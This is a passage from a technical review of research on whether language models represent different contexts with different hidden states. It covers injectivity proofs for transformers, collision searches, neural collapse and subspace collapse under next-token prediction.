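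The evidence from trained networks is weaker than the proof. The CIFAR-10 image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained had only two dimensions in the final representation. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but their predictions differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. Two dimensions also leave much less room than the hundreds or thousands in a language model.

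In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, asked what would rule such cases out. They compared the models' scores directly, using the root-mean-square distance between their score vectors. If this distance is small enough, the states must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees a small score distance only if no token's probability ever falls below some floor τ, and even then the guarantee is weak:

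(score distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL

With a probability floor of one in a billion, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats still allows a score distance of about 131,000. That is a difference of nearly 600 in every score if the distance is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The limit is this loose, again, because of tokens with almost no probability.

This matters in practice for distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match the teacher's scores kept more of the teacher's linear structure than those trained to minimise KL divergence.

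### What one-hot targets leave free

Each training example has a one-hot target, which marks one token as correct and all the others as wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *NITP* that such targets constrain hidden states too weakly. In their account, the loss controls a state mainly along the correct token's row, and the state can change in most other directions without raising the loss.

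The curvature of the loss in a given direction measures how sharply the loss rises with movement in that direction near its minimum. With softmax, it equals the variance, under the model's own prediction, of the rows' components in that direction. If the rows for "Paris" and "Rome" are 2 units apart, the curvature after A along the line between them is 0.98 × 0.02 × 4, or about 0.08. In a direction that separates only a one-in-a-million token from the rest, with the same gap of 2, the curvature is about 0.000004, so the loss still constrains that direction, but about 20,000 times more weakly.

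Zhang and colleagues tracked final-layer states during ordinary training. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions the states really use, fell quickly, and the average cosine similarity between states rose. When they also trained the final-layer state to predict the vector that an early layer of the same model would compute for the next token, the effective rank stayed higher and the cosine similarity rose less.

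Their most relevant comparison is between two 3-billion-parameter models that differed only in the training objective. Both had a loss of 2.006 nats per token on held-out text from the Pile, a large public text collection. The researchers averaged each model's final states over the tokens of a sentence and used the averages, without further training of the model, on 25 tasks such as classifying sentences and judging their similarity. The model with the extra training task scored 41.6 on average, compared with 39.2 for the ordinary model, and did better on 23 of the 25 tasks.

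The gains extended to ordinary benchmarks. The average over 13 benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 42.9 for a model with 9 billion parameters and from 52.4 to 54.0 for one with 45 billion.

These results are good evidence that models with equal loss can have usefully different states, but they don't show that ordinary training merges contexts with different predictions. States can lie in a narrow cone and still be far enough apart for the head to give different predictions, as the pair with a cosine similarity of 0.997 illustrates.

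Spreading the states out didn't help by itself either. When Zhang and colleagues only penalised similarity between the states of different tokens, the model averaged 20.8 over five benchmarks, slightly below the 21.1 from ordinary training. Training the model to also predict the next token's early-layer vector raised the average to 23.6. The benefit seems to come much more from what the extra task makes the states encode than from the distances between them.

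### Earlier layers

The bound applies to the vector that enters the head, because the model computes the whole prediction from it. No single vector in an earlier layer determines the prediction in this way. Before the first attention step, for example, A and B have the same vector at the last position.

For an earlier layer, the argument therefore constrains only the joint state of all positions. If A and B had the same vectors at every position in some layer, everything the model computed from them would be the same too. The vectors must differ somewhere, but any one position may hold the same vector for both. The required distance can also be smaller than at the head. If the remaining layers can magnify a difference by a factor of 100, a joint difference of 0.0152 is enough to produce a final difference of 1.52.

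Nielsen and colleagues say the corresponding problem is open for comparisons between models. Their results relate predictions to final states, and extending them to earlier layers would require new theorems about intermediate representations.

*Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) reports that vectors for clearly different questions collapsed together in a system where those vectors were not the only route to the answer. Seddik and Fard studied chains of three language models, a planner, a refiner and a solver, that pass vectors to each other instead of text. They kept the language models fixed and trained only the small networks that convert one model's hidden states into input for the next. The only training signal was cross-entropy on the final answer.

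A collision between these vectors harms performance when the solver depends on them, and Seddik and Fard prove a lower bound on the harm. But the solver also reads the question itself and can often find the answer without the vectors. On those questions the loss is already low, so training does little to improve the vectors. Seddik and Fard also note that cross-entropy scores each example separately, so it cannot distinguish a collision from two hard questions. When they added training terms that acted on the vectors directly, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the three-model systems.

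The analogy with a transformer is loose because the language models were frozen. Still, attention lets later layers get the same information in many ways, so low loss doesn't require each intermediate vector to contain it.

### Contexts outside the training data

A context that never occurs in the training distribution has zero weight in the excess loss, so the model's state and prediction for that context don't affect the training loss. A model can therefore reach low loss without representing two such contexts differently, or representing one of them differently from a context that does occur in training.

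Dalla Riva proves two results about world states that the training data never distinguish. First, the simplest encoding with zero excess loss on the training data merges these states, so it has positive excess loss on any new data that do distinguish them. Second, two decoders can be equally good on the training data and still disagree about the new contexts, so training doesn't determine which of them a model will learn.

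To look for this pattern, Dalla Riva trained several very small transformers on English, French and German text, then tested them on Italian, Finnish and a transcription of the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script. The models' loss and their disagreement with each other were higher on Italian and Finnish than on the training languages, and higher still on the Voynich text. That fits the theory, but almost any account of learning would predict worse performance on an unfamiliar language, so the experiment doesn't show that merged states caused the errors.

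Adding new training data can restore a missing distinction. When two sources are mixed, the separation between two world states is the average of their separations in each source, weighted by that source's share of the mixture. Suppose a pair of states has a separation of 0.01 in the original data and 0.41 in the new data, and a model learns the distinction only if the separation in the mixture is above 0.05. The new data must then make up more than 10% of the mixture.

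Dalla Riva tested recovery with brackets in Lisp, a programming language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. In the first experiment, a special token after each piece of code marked whether its brackets balanced, and α controlled how much of the training data included this token. The loss on the token fell from 25.6 with no labelled data to 0.19 with only labelled data. The loss starts so high because a model gives almost no probability to a token that was absent from its training data, so much of the improvement may have come from learning that the token exists.

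The second experiment avoided this problem by using no labels. Here α was the share of training code that kept its brackets. Dalla Riva compared the model's loss on unseen code with its loss on the same code after shuffling the brackets. A model that has learned how brackets work should have a higher loss on the shuffled version. The difference was −0.002 when none of the training code kept its brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did.

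Dalla Riva also simulated selection among models trained with different values of α, more often copying those that did better on the bracket test. Over 25 generations, the average α rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Developers who choose between models by their test results could similarly favour training data that teach a distinction, even if learning it would have done little to reduce the original training loss.

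The test code in the second experiment was new to the models, so they could not have told the two versions apart by remembering particular contexts and must have learned something general about brackets. This supports the reply that contexts share features, at least for one feature of very regular text. But Dalla Riva measured only predictions, so the distances between the underlying hidden states could have been large or small.

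## The case that the architecture separates all contexts, whatever the loss

In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues argued that a transformer represents different contexts differently even when low loss doesn't require it. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proves that a decoder-only transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that with probability one every context has its own hidden state. They attribute this to the architecture and call the model's representations lossless.

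The claim goes against a common intuition that a model would lose information if its parts can give the same output for different inputs. Several parts of a transformer can do this. For example, layer normalisation rescales vectors inside each layer. It begins by subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates, so it gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13).

But a language model receives only sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length, rather than arbitrary vectors, so the number of possible contexts is finite. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts. A many-to-one function can easily be injective on a finite set. Squaring turns both 2 and −2 into 4, but if we draw a million real numbers at random between −10 and 10, the probability that any two have the same square is zero.

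The theorem is also consistent with many different questions having the same one-word answer, because it is about the vector that enters the output head, not the text the model then writes.

### Collisions as coincidences among parameters

The proof takes two contexts and asks which parameter settings would make them collide. Let s and s′ be the contexts, θ the list of all the model's parameters, and r(s; θ) the hidden state for s. Define

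h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two contexts collide exactly where h(θ) is zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series, which is like a polynomial with possibly infinitely many terms. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions, as well as quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer is built from such functions. Its matrix multiplications are polynomials, and softmax divides exponentials by a positive sum. Layer normalisation divides by the square root of a variance plus a small positive constant, so its denominator is never zero.

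An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. An analytic function therefore can't be zero throughout one region and positive in another. ReLU, an activation function (the nonlinear step inside a feed-forward network), returns zero for every negative input and returns every positive input unchanged, so it is not analytic.

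To show that h is not zero everywhere, we only need one parameter setting that separates the two contexts. If they differ in length or in their last token, we can set all the attention and feed-forward weights to zero. The final state is then just the last token's embedding plus its position vector, and we can choose these vectors so that the two final states differ.

Example contexts A and B differ only at the fourth token, "France" or "Italy", so the difference has to come through attention. The construction gives "France" and "is" the same embedding and every other token an embedding of zero. It then sets one attention head, a unit that computes one set of attention weights, to put most of its weight on the fourth position and copy the shared embedding in proportion to the weight it receives. Suppose that in A the head puts 90% of its weight on the fourth position and spreads the rest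 evenly over the other four. Its output is then 0.9 from "France" plus 0.025 from "is", or 0.925. In B the output is at most 0.025, all from "is", because "Italy" has an embedding of zero. The later layers have weights of zero and pass this difference on unchanged.

A model with these parameters would predict text badly, but the argument only requires that it exist. Its existence shows that h is not zero everywhere, so the parameter settings where A and B collide have measure zero. Developers initialise parameters at random, usually from a normal or uniform distribution, and any distribution with a density assigns probability zero to a set of measure zero.

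The same reasoning works for every other pair, with a different hand-built setting where necessary. There are finitely many pairs, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. A randomly initialised transformer is therefore injective on all contexts up to its maximum length.

### Why gradient descent doesn't create collisions

Training changes the parameters, and it might conceivably drive them into the collision set. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with

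φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is the step size and L is the loss on the current examples. A toy model with one parameter and a loss of θ²/2 shows what could go wrong. The gradient is θ, so a step size of 1 sends every starting value to exactly zero. If zero happened to be a collision, one step would be enough to cause it. With a step size of 0.5, each step halves θ. The possible values crowd closer together, but they still fill an interval, and the probability of landing on any particular value is still zero.

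The proof has to show that real training steps are like the halving step. The Jacobian determinant of φ measures how much a step expands or shrinks small volumes around θ, and it is zero where the step flattens them completely. In the toy model it is 1 − η. For a transformer it is again an analytic function of the parameters, so one setting with a nonzero determinant shows that flattening happens only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues use the setting in which every parameter is zero. There the determinant is

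(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ

where d is the dimension of the hidden state and w is the difference between the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. For a one-hot target, the length of w is slightly less than 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1. The theorem's restriction on step sizes comes from this calculation, and it costs little, because the learning rates that developers use are far below 1.

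Away from the set of measure zero, each training step is locally a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. It can stretch or squeeze a region of parameter space but can't flatten it, so if the parameters have a density before the step, they have one afterwards. In technical terms, training preserves absolute continuity. Repeating the argument for each step shows that the trained parameters also avoid the collision set with probability one, regardless of how the training examples are ordered or grouped into batches.

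### What the theorem assumes

Besides some trivial conditions, such as at least four coordinates in each hidden state and at least one attention head in each layer, the theorem assumes that:

- contexts have a fixed maximum length
- the activation functions are analytic
- the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density
- training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent
- every step size is between 0 and 1
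- all calculations use real numbers, with no rounding.

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all the functions are analytic. But several of the 18, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. A tiny change in a parameter can switch a token from one network to another and make the output jump, so these models as a whole aren't analytic. Treating each pattern of routing separately can probably repair the proof. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), a follow-up paper, allows for models that are analytic only in pieces.

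The original proof covers plain gradient descent and its mini-batch versions, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each parameter's steps using running averages of past gradients. According to the follow-up, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Adam also satisfies the necessary conditions almost everywhere, so injectivity should still hold after training with it, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

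The proof depends on how the model encodes position. It covers models that add a learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Mistral and many other recent models instead use rotary position embeddings, which affect the attention scores but not the vectors that attention averages. Suppose one context is "the" repeated twice and another is "the" repeated three times. In a rotary model, every position in both contexts starts with the same vector, and an average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the attention weights. This holds in every layer, so the two contexts have the same final state at every parameter setting, and h is zero everywhere. Putting a special start token before every context, as Llama and Mistral do by default, removes this exception, because attention then averages the repeated tokens with a different one.

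The theorem also needs the restriction to finitely many training steps. After 100 halving steps, the parameter in the toy model is about 10³⁰ times smaller than at the start, but it reaches zero only in the limit. If that parameter were the distance between two hidden states, the states would remain distinct after every step but come arbitrarily close. The theorem therefore allows training to keep bringing the hidden states of different contexts closer together.

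The theorem assumes real numbers, but a computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits. The settings it can store therefore form a finite set, which has measure zero, so the theorem leaves open whether any of them makes the model injective. It would be a strange coincidence if ordinary trained models all fell into the collision set, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Rounding the hidden states is a further problem, which matters most for long contexts.

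Someone can deliberately create collisions by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that any two contexts that differ only in those tokens collide. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge such cases but argue that random initialisation and standard training never produce them.

### What the loss contributes

This argument hardly depends on next-token prediction. The proof uses the loss only as a smooth function that updates the parameters, and the theorem holds for any sequence of training contexts and any target distributions. It therefore applies to a model trained on randomly shuffled text and to one trained to predict "Paris" after every context. It also applies before any training, when the model's predictions are useless.

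The theorem separates A from C just as it separates A from B, so it does not show what the loss requires. In the coin problem, a predictor can discard the order of the tosses, but a transformer will almost surely have a different state for each of the three possible orders of two heads and a tail. The loss argument also left open whether a transformer might merge one rare pair of contexts and keep the rest separate. The theorem shows that the probability of an exact merger is zero, even for a single pair.

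The theorem gives no lower bound on the distance between hidden states. It holds even if they have only four coordinates. If all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ contexts had states of length at most 1 in four dimensions, at least two of the states would have to be within 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴ of each other, and the model would still count as injective.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, two large collections of general text and a collection of Python code, and compared the last-position states of all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two states in four of the models.

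| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

All these distances are far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They grow with depth, and the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families show the same tendency. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance also rose with text length at first, then levelled off. But transformer vectors often get longer in later layers, so some of the growth with depth may be a change of scale. Scale may also differ between models, so these distances don't show that Phi-4-mini separates contexts better than Llama does.

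The closest pairs were nearly identical texts. In the examples from Llama and Mistral, the two texts were the same Python code, except that one ended with at least one extra line break.

A separate experiment measured the effect of storing the weights less precisely. These are the smallest distances in the final layer:

| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
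| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

Again there were no collisions. Two larger models with 4-bit weights, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-70B, had minimum distances of 8.759 and 3.975. According to the paper's text, this rounding (known as quantisation) "more than doubles" the minimum distance. That is true of all three models with 8-bit weights, but only of Phi-4-mini with 4-bit weights, where the increase is 79% for Llama and 54% for Mistral.

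The full-precision figures also differ between the two tables. Llama's minimum is 0.620 in one and 1.274 in the other, while Mistral's is 1.274 and 1.136, respectively. The tables might be based on different samples of text. If so, the choice of sample can change Llama's minimum by a factor of two, which is more than the apparent effect of 4-bit weights. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rounding the weights pushes contexts apart, though it does give good evidence that rounding doesn't cause collisions in ordinary text.

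A random sample of texts might miss the contexts most likely to collide. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten texts with the closest states in GPT-2 Small and in Gemma 3 1B, and extended each one with every token in the model's vocabulary. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model and finding no collisions. That pair count fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary allows just over 34 billion pairs of tokens, or about 343 billion for ten texts. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 500,000 extended texts and at most 126 billion pairs.

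The match with Gemma also implies that the test compared only extensions of the same text, which differ only in their last token. These are the easiest contexts to separate, because the last token's embedding enters the last position directly. Despite its enormous size, the test therefore provides little evidence on whether attention carries differences in earlier tokens to the final state.

A smaller experiment is more informative on this point. The researchers took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and followed each with the same words, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The obvious next word is always "dog". Because all the contexts end in the same tokens, only attention can bring the differences between passages to the last position. Across about 50 million pairs of contexts, the smallest distances in the final layer were 3.494 for Mistral, 6.227 for Llama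 and 18.913 for Phi-4-mini.

So these models do keep differences in the final state that have almost no effect on the next word. But the contexts needn't have identical predictions, since "dog" may be the most likely word every time while its exact probability varies from passage to passage. And a minimum distance of 6.227 could indicate either a tight cluster or a loose one, depending on how far apart unrelated contexts usually are.

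Another test compared contexts that had the same answer but different last tokens. The researchers wrote translation and addition exercises in several versions that differed only in the separator before each answer, such as an arrow or a colon. Over about 140,000 pairs, the smallest final-layer distances ranged from 2.348 for Mistral on translation to 37.262 for Phi-4-mini on addition. This too was an easy case, because the contexts ended in different separators.

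A hash function would also pass all these tests. SHA-256 turns any text into a scrambled 256-bit number. There are more possible texts than numbers, so some texts must collide, meaning they produce the same number, but the chance of finding a collision among 5 billion random pairs is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸. Finding no collisions in a sample therefore can't establish that a function is injective, or that its outputs preserve anything about the text in a form that another program could use.

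The reply is that the claim rests on the proof, which covers every context up to the maximum length, including the vast majority that no experiment will ever reach. The tests only check whether rounding makes real computers behave differently from the idealised model. They could have revealed such a difference, but they showed no sign of one.

This reply works for injectivity, but the objection about use also applies to the theorem, because an injective function can still scramble its input thoroughly. The measurements give one reason to think transformers are unlike hash functions. The closest states came from nearly identical texts, whereas a good hash function makes the outputs for two such texts look unrelated. SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering the text from hidden states, bears more directly on whether the information is usable.

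### From hidden states to predictions

Different hidden states can produce the same prediction. In the models the theorem covers, the head begins with layer normalisation, so states that differ by the same amount in every coordinate give the same next-token distribution.

In September 2026, Hu, Koyejo and Potts extended the theorem to this last stage in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Under the same assumptions, any two different contexts almost surely have different predicted distributions. The proof closely follows the original. The predicted distribution is also an analytic function of the parameters, so it is enough to find one setting that gives the two contexts different predictions. Hu and colleagues start from the hand-built setting that gives the contexts different states, adjusted so that the states still differ after normalisation. They then set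 the head's first row to one normalised state, its second row to the other, and every other row to zero, so the first token scores highest after one context and the second token scores highest after the other. The argument about training is unchanged. Hu and colleagues say that the extension follows immediately from the earlier work and inherits all its caveats.

Hu and colleagues needed the result to study whether someone who sees only a model's questions and answers can identify its system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the user's text. They consider the average loss of the same model on those answers under various candidate prompts. The only part of this loss that depends on the candidate is the KL divergence from the predictions under the true prompt to those under the candidate, so the true prompt always gives the lowest possible loss. If different contexts always have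 different predictions, every other prompt has a positive divergence, and only the true prompt reaches the minimum.

This assumes unlimited data sampled from the model's full distribution without filtering. The theorem also doesn't establish how much higher the loss is under a wrong prompt. The difference was easy to measure when Hu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and then had it continue sequences of numbers. On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.410 under the true prompts and 0.516 under the model's default prompt, so the instruction had clearly changed the predictions despite having no obvious connection to numbers.

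The extension implies that, in the coin problem, a transformer almost surely predicts a slightly different probability of heads for each order of two heads and a tail, although the correct probability is the same for all of them. It can therefore be exactly right about at most one order, and its excess loss on such data can't reach exactly zero after any finite amount of training. The remaining loss may be far too small to notice, since an error of one millionth in the probability of heads adds only about 2 × 10⁻¹² nats.

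## The case that training merges contexts with the same continuation

"Paris" almost always follows both A and C, so the loss hardly depends on how far apart their states are. The injectivity theorem rules out only a distance of exactly zero. According to the merging view, training pulls the two states closer together the longer it runs.

### Neural collapse in image classifiers

The idea comes from image classification, where each input has one correct label instead of a next token. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three types of network on seven standard image datasets. They trained each network for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data), continuing long after it classified nearly all its training images correctly. The cross-entropy can still fall at that stage, because the network can always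 assign higher probability to the correct labels.

During this terminal phase, the final-layer states developed a pattern that Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. The states of all images with the same label shrank towards their average. The averages for different labels approached equal lengths, with equal angles between them that were as wide as possible. With K labels, the cosine of each angle tends to −1/(K − 1), so the averages for three labels form an equilateral triangle and those for four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a simplex. Each label's row in the output head also came to point in the same direction as the average state for that label.

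This arrangement ignores what the pictures show. A cat ends up as far from a dog as from a lorry.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) reports that inspection of deep networks, and of a brain area that recognises objects, does not support neural collapse. Timing may partly explain the disagreement, since Papyan and colleagues looked at training images at the end of long training runs.

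### Why free vectors merge

To explain the pattern, *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed a model that leaves out almost the whole network. In this unconstrained-features model, the state of each training example is a free parameter, which training adjusts directly along with the output head. The justification is that a large enough network could produce any set of states. Applied to language, the model gives A and C separate free vectors and doesn't use the words in either context.

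Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, added weight decay. Apart from a bias term, they minimise

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

where W contains the rows of the head, H contains all the states, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Without the two penalties, the vectors would grow for ever, because longer vectors allow more confident predictions. In a real network, weight decay acts on the parameters and not on the states. Zhu and colleagues argue that it still limits the states indirectly, since small weights and bounded inputs can't produce very long states.

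With the penalty, all examples with the same label have the same state at the optimum. To see why, suppose two such examples have different states h₁ and h₂, and we move both to the midpoint. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the state, so the loss at the midpoint is no higher than the average of the two original losses. The average squared length falls by ‖h₁ − h₂‖²/4, which lowers the penalty. The total therefore goes down, so the original states were not optimal.

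The states (2, −8) and (2, −18) from the earlier example with "Paris", "Rome" and "Oslo" gave almost identical predictions. Their average squared length is 198, while their midpoint, (2, −13), has a squared length of 173. Even a tiny penalty on squared length would favour merging them if they had the same target.

The argument works for any head and any number of labels. It also works for two contexts with the same next-token distribution, as long as they are equally common. If one is more common, its prediction loss has more weight relative to the penalty on its state, so the two optimal states can differ.

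Zhu and colleagues prove that when all labels are equally common and the states have at least as many coordinates as there are labels, every optimum is a simplex in which each state is a fixed multiple of the row for its correct label. If the states have more coordinates than there are labels, every local minimum of the objective is one of these optima, so gradient descent should not get stuck at a worse solution.

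They also trained ordinary image classifiers with three different optimisers, and all three produced neural collapse. It persisted even when they assigned the labels at random. Images with the same random label have nothing in common except that label, so the merging can't depend on resemblance between them.

A simplex of K points needs at least K − 1 dimensions, and *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2020) calls this condition crucial for its proof. Pythia-70m has about 100 times as many tokens as coordinates per state, so its states can't form a simplex with one corner for each token. But the midpoint argument doesn't need the simplex, so having too few dimensions wouldn't prevent contexts with the same continuation from merging.

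None of this contradicts the injectivity theorem. The states are exactly equal only at the optimum, and training may keep approaching the optimum without ever reaching it, just as the parameter that halves at every step never reaches zero.

### Several possible next tokens

An image usually has one label, but different tokens can follow the same context. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, Christos Thrampoulidis therefore groups the training examples by context and gives each distinct context a soft label, which lists how often each token followed it in the training data. For "She is excellent at her role as a", the soft label might give "doctor", "lawyer" and "reviewer" different frequencies above zero, and "run" a frequency of zero. The context's support is the set of tokens with frequencies above zero.

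With these labels, the lowest possible training loss is the entropy of the observed next-word frequencies, which differs from the entropy of the language. If a context occurs once in the training data, its observed entropy is zero, however uncertain the next word was.

Thrampoulidis asks when a linear head can approach the training floor, given fixed states for the contexts. Two conditions must hold:

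- Compatibility: some head gives the supported tokens of every context the right score differences. If one token is three times as frequent as another, its score must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10.
- Separability: some head gives all the supported tokens of a context the same score and every other token a score at least 1 lower.

Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so no finite head reaches the floor. But adding γ times the second head to the first doesn't change the ratios between supported tokens, and as γ grows, the probabilities of all the other tokens tend to zero. Both conditions hold if the states are linearly independent, which requires them to have at least as many coordinates as there are distinct contexts. That is very demanding for fixed states, though a network that also learns its states may need fewer coordinates.

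In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), Zhao, Behnia, Thrampoulidis and colleagues then made the states free parameters too. They used the unconstrained-features model with soft labels and studied what happens as weight decay shrinks to zero. They treat this limit as a stand-in for ever longer training without weight decay, which they acknowledge is a heuristic.

Their result concerns the matrix L of scores, which has a row for each token and a column for each context. If the states have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens, then

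L ≈ L_in + G × L_mm

where G grows without limit. The matrix L_in is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. It stays finite and sets the ratios between supported tokens. The matrix L_mm separates supported tokens from all the others and depends only on which tokens are in each support. It tends to have low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns make up all its columns, because penalising the lengths of the states and rows favours score matrices with few independent patterns.

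As G grows, G × L_mm dominates, so contexts with the same support end up with representations that point in the same direction, even if their next-token frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse.

### Three contexts and four tokens

A small example shows how much this collapse merges and how much it leaves apart. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "tea", "coffee", "red" and "blue", and the training data contain three equally common contexts:

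- X, "In the morning she drinks", followed by "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10%
- Y, "After lunch he orders", followed by "tea" 10% of the time and "coffee" 90%
- Z, "The front door is", followed by "red" and "blue" half the time each.

X and Y have the same support but very different distributions, the same ones as in Chedid's example. For large G, the theory gives these scores:

| Token | X | Y | Z |
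|---|---|---|---|
| tea | G/2 + 1.10 | G/2 − 1.10 | −G/2 |
| coffee | G/2 − 1.10 | G/2 + 1.10 | −G/2 |
| red | −G/2 | −G/2 | G/2 |
| blue | −G/2 | −G/2 | G/2 |

The terms with G come from L_mm, and the terms of 1.10 come from L_in. Every column of L_mm is the same vector or its negative, so L_mm has rank 1. After X, the logit of "tea" is always 2.20 higher than that of "coffee", which makes "tea" nine times as likely because 2.20 is ln 9. When G is 10, "red" and "blue" together have a probability of about 0.00003 after X.

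The penalties also determine the states, up to rotation and reflection, because they select the split of the scores into states and rows that has the smallest total squared length. The states need only two coordinates, and are (a, 1.05) for X, (a, −1.05) for Y and (−a, 0) for Z, where a is the square root of G/√3.

| G | a | Cosine similarity of X and Y | Distance from X to Y | Distance from X to Z |
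|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.68 | 2.10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 0.96 | 2.10 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 0.996 | 2.10 | 48.1 |

The cosine similarity of X and Y tends to 1, but the distance between them doesn't shrink. They appear to be merging only because everything else moves away. The second coordinate keeps them from merging completely, which would raise the average loss on the two contexts by 0.368 nats. If "tea" also followed Y 90% of the time, then by the midpoint argument X and Y would have exactly the same state.

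So subspace collapse is compatible with the view that low loss keeps different predictions apart. X and Y stay further apart than the loss requires. The minimum distance derived from the loss shrinks as the rows of the head grow longer, but the actual distance stays at 2.10.

The example also shows a weakness in the theory's use of supports, which treat a token that followed a context once the same as one that followed it a thousand times. If one misprint puts "Rome" after A and another puts "Paris" after B, the two contexts can have the same support, and according to the theory, training then turns their states toward the same direction. A larger sample of text would contain more of these rare continuations, so which contexts share a support depends partly on the amount of data.

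Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer transformer on about 3,050 examples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the floor. The examples contained about 400 distinct five-word contexts and a vocabulary of 104 words. The cosine similarities between the transformer's states closely resembled the pattern in the free-vector model and the pattern calculated from the data alone. States for contexts with the same support pointed in nearly the same direction. The states for "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" also aligned closely, because similar sets of words are likely to follow the two contexts.

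A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 complete stories gave similar results. The exact calculation required too much compute for the roughly 100,000 distinct contexts, so the researchers approximated it using the overlap between supports. Contexts with no next tokens in common had low similarity.

These experiments are good evidence that a real transformer can behave like a set of free vectors. But the researchers chose conditions that suit the theory, with more coordinates than tokens and a loss very close to the floor. They also compared cosine similarities rather than distances.

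### Contexts that occur only once

In 2024, Thrampoulidis called the case in which every context has only one next token "essentially improbable" in practice. That is reasonable for contexts of a few words. But long contexts almost never recur. *Structure Before Collapse*, which Thrampoulidis co-wrote with Yize Zhao and Isabel Papadimitriou, argues that most predictions in modern training come from contexts that occur only once. Each of these contexts has a one-hot label, so the theory treats it like an image with a single class label.

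When each context has one next token and all next tokens are equally common, the theory predicts an arrangement of contexts that doesn't depend on their meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) note in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* that the labels in such data provide no interesting conceptual structure. If A, B and C each occur once in such data, A and C should merge because "Paris" follows both. A should be as far from B as from "The front door is", although A and B are both about capital cities.

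Suppose that "She has always dreamed of" also occurs once and that the next word happens to be "Paris". The theory also makes the odd prediction that training will merge this context with A, even though hundreds of other words could have followed it. The merger doesn't raise the training loss, since both examples have the same label, but it would raise the loss on new text, where the two contexts have very different continuations. On data of this kind, the theory's end state is therefore a model that has memorised its training text and doesn't predict new text well.

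Language models learn about meaning. *Beyond Co-occurence*, the ICLR 2026 version of *Structure Before Collapse*, gives the example that models learn "red" is more similar to "blue" than to "circle". Earlier theories attributed such similarities to shared next tokens, but that explanation doesn't cover contexts that occur only once and have different next tokens.

### Structure that forms early and dissolves

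To find out where this structure comes from, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained small transformers on artificial languages. *Beyond Co-occurence* describes one language and *Structure Before Collapse* describes three. In those three, each training context has exactly one next token, and the models predict only that token. The first two languages ensure that there is only one next token by giving every context a unique ID.

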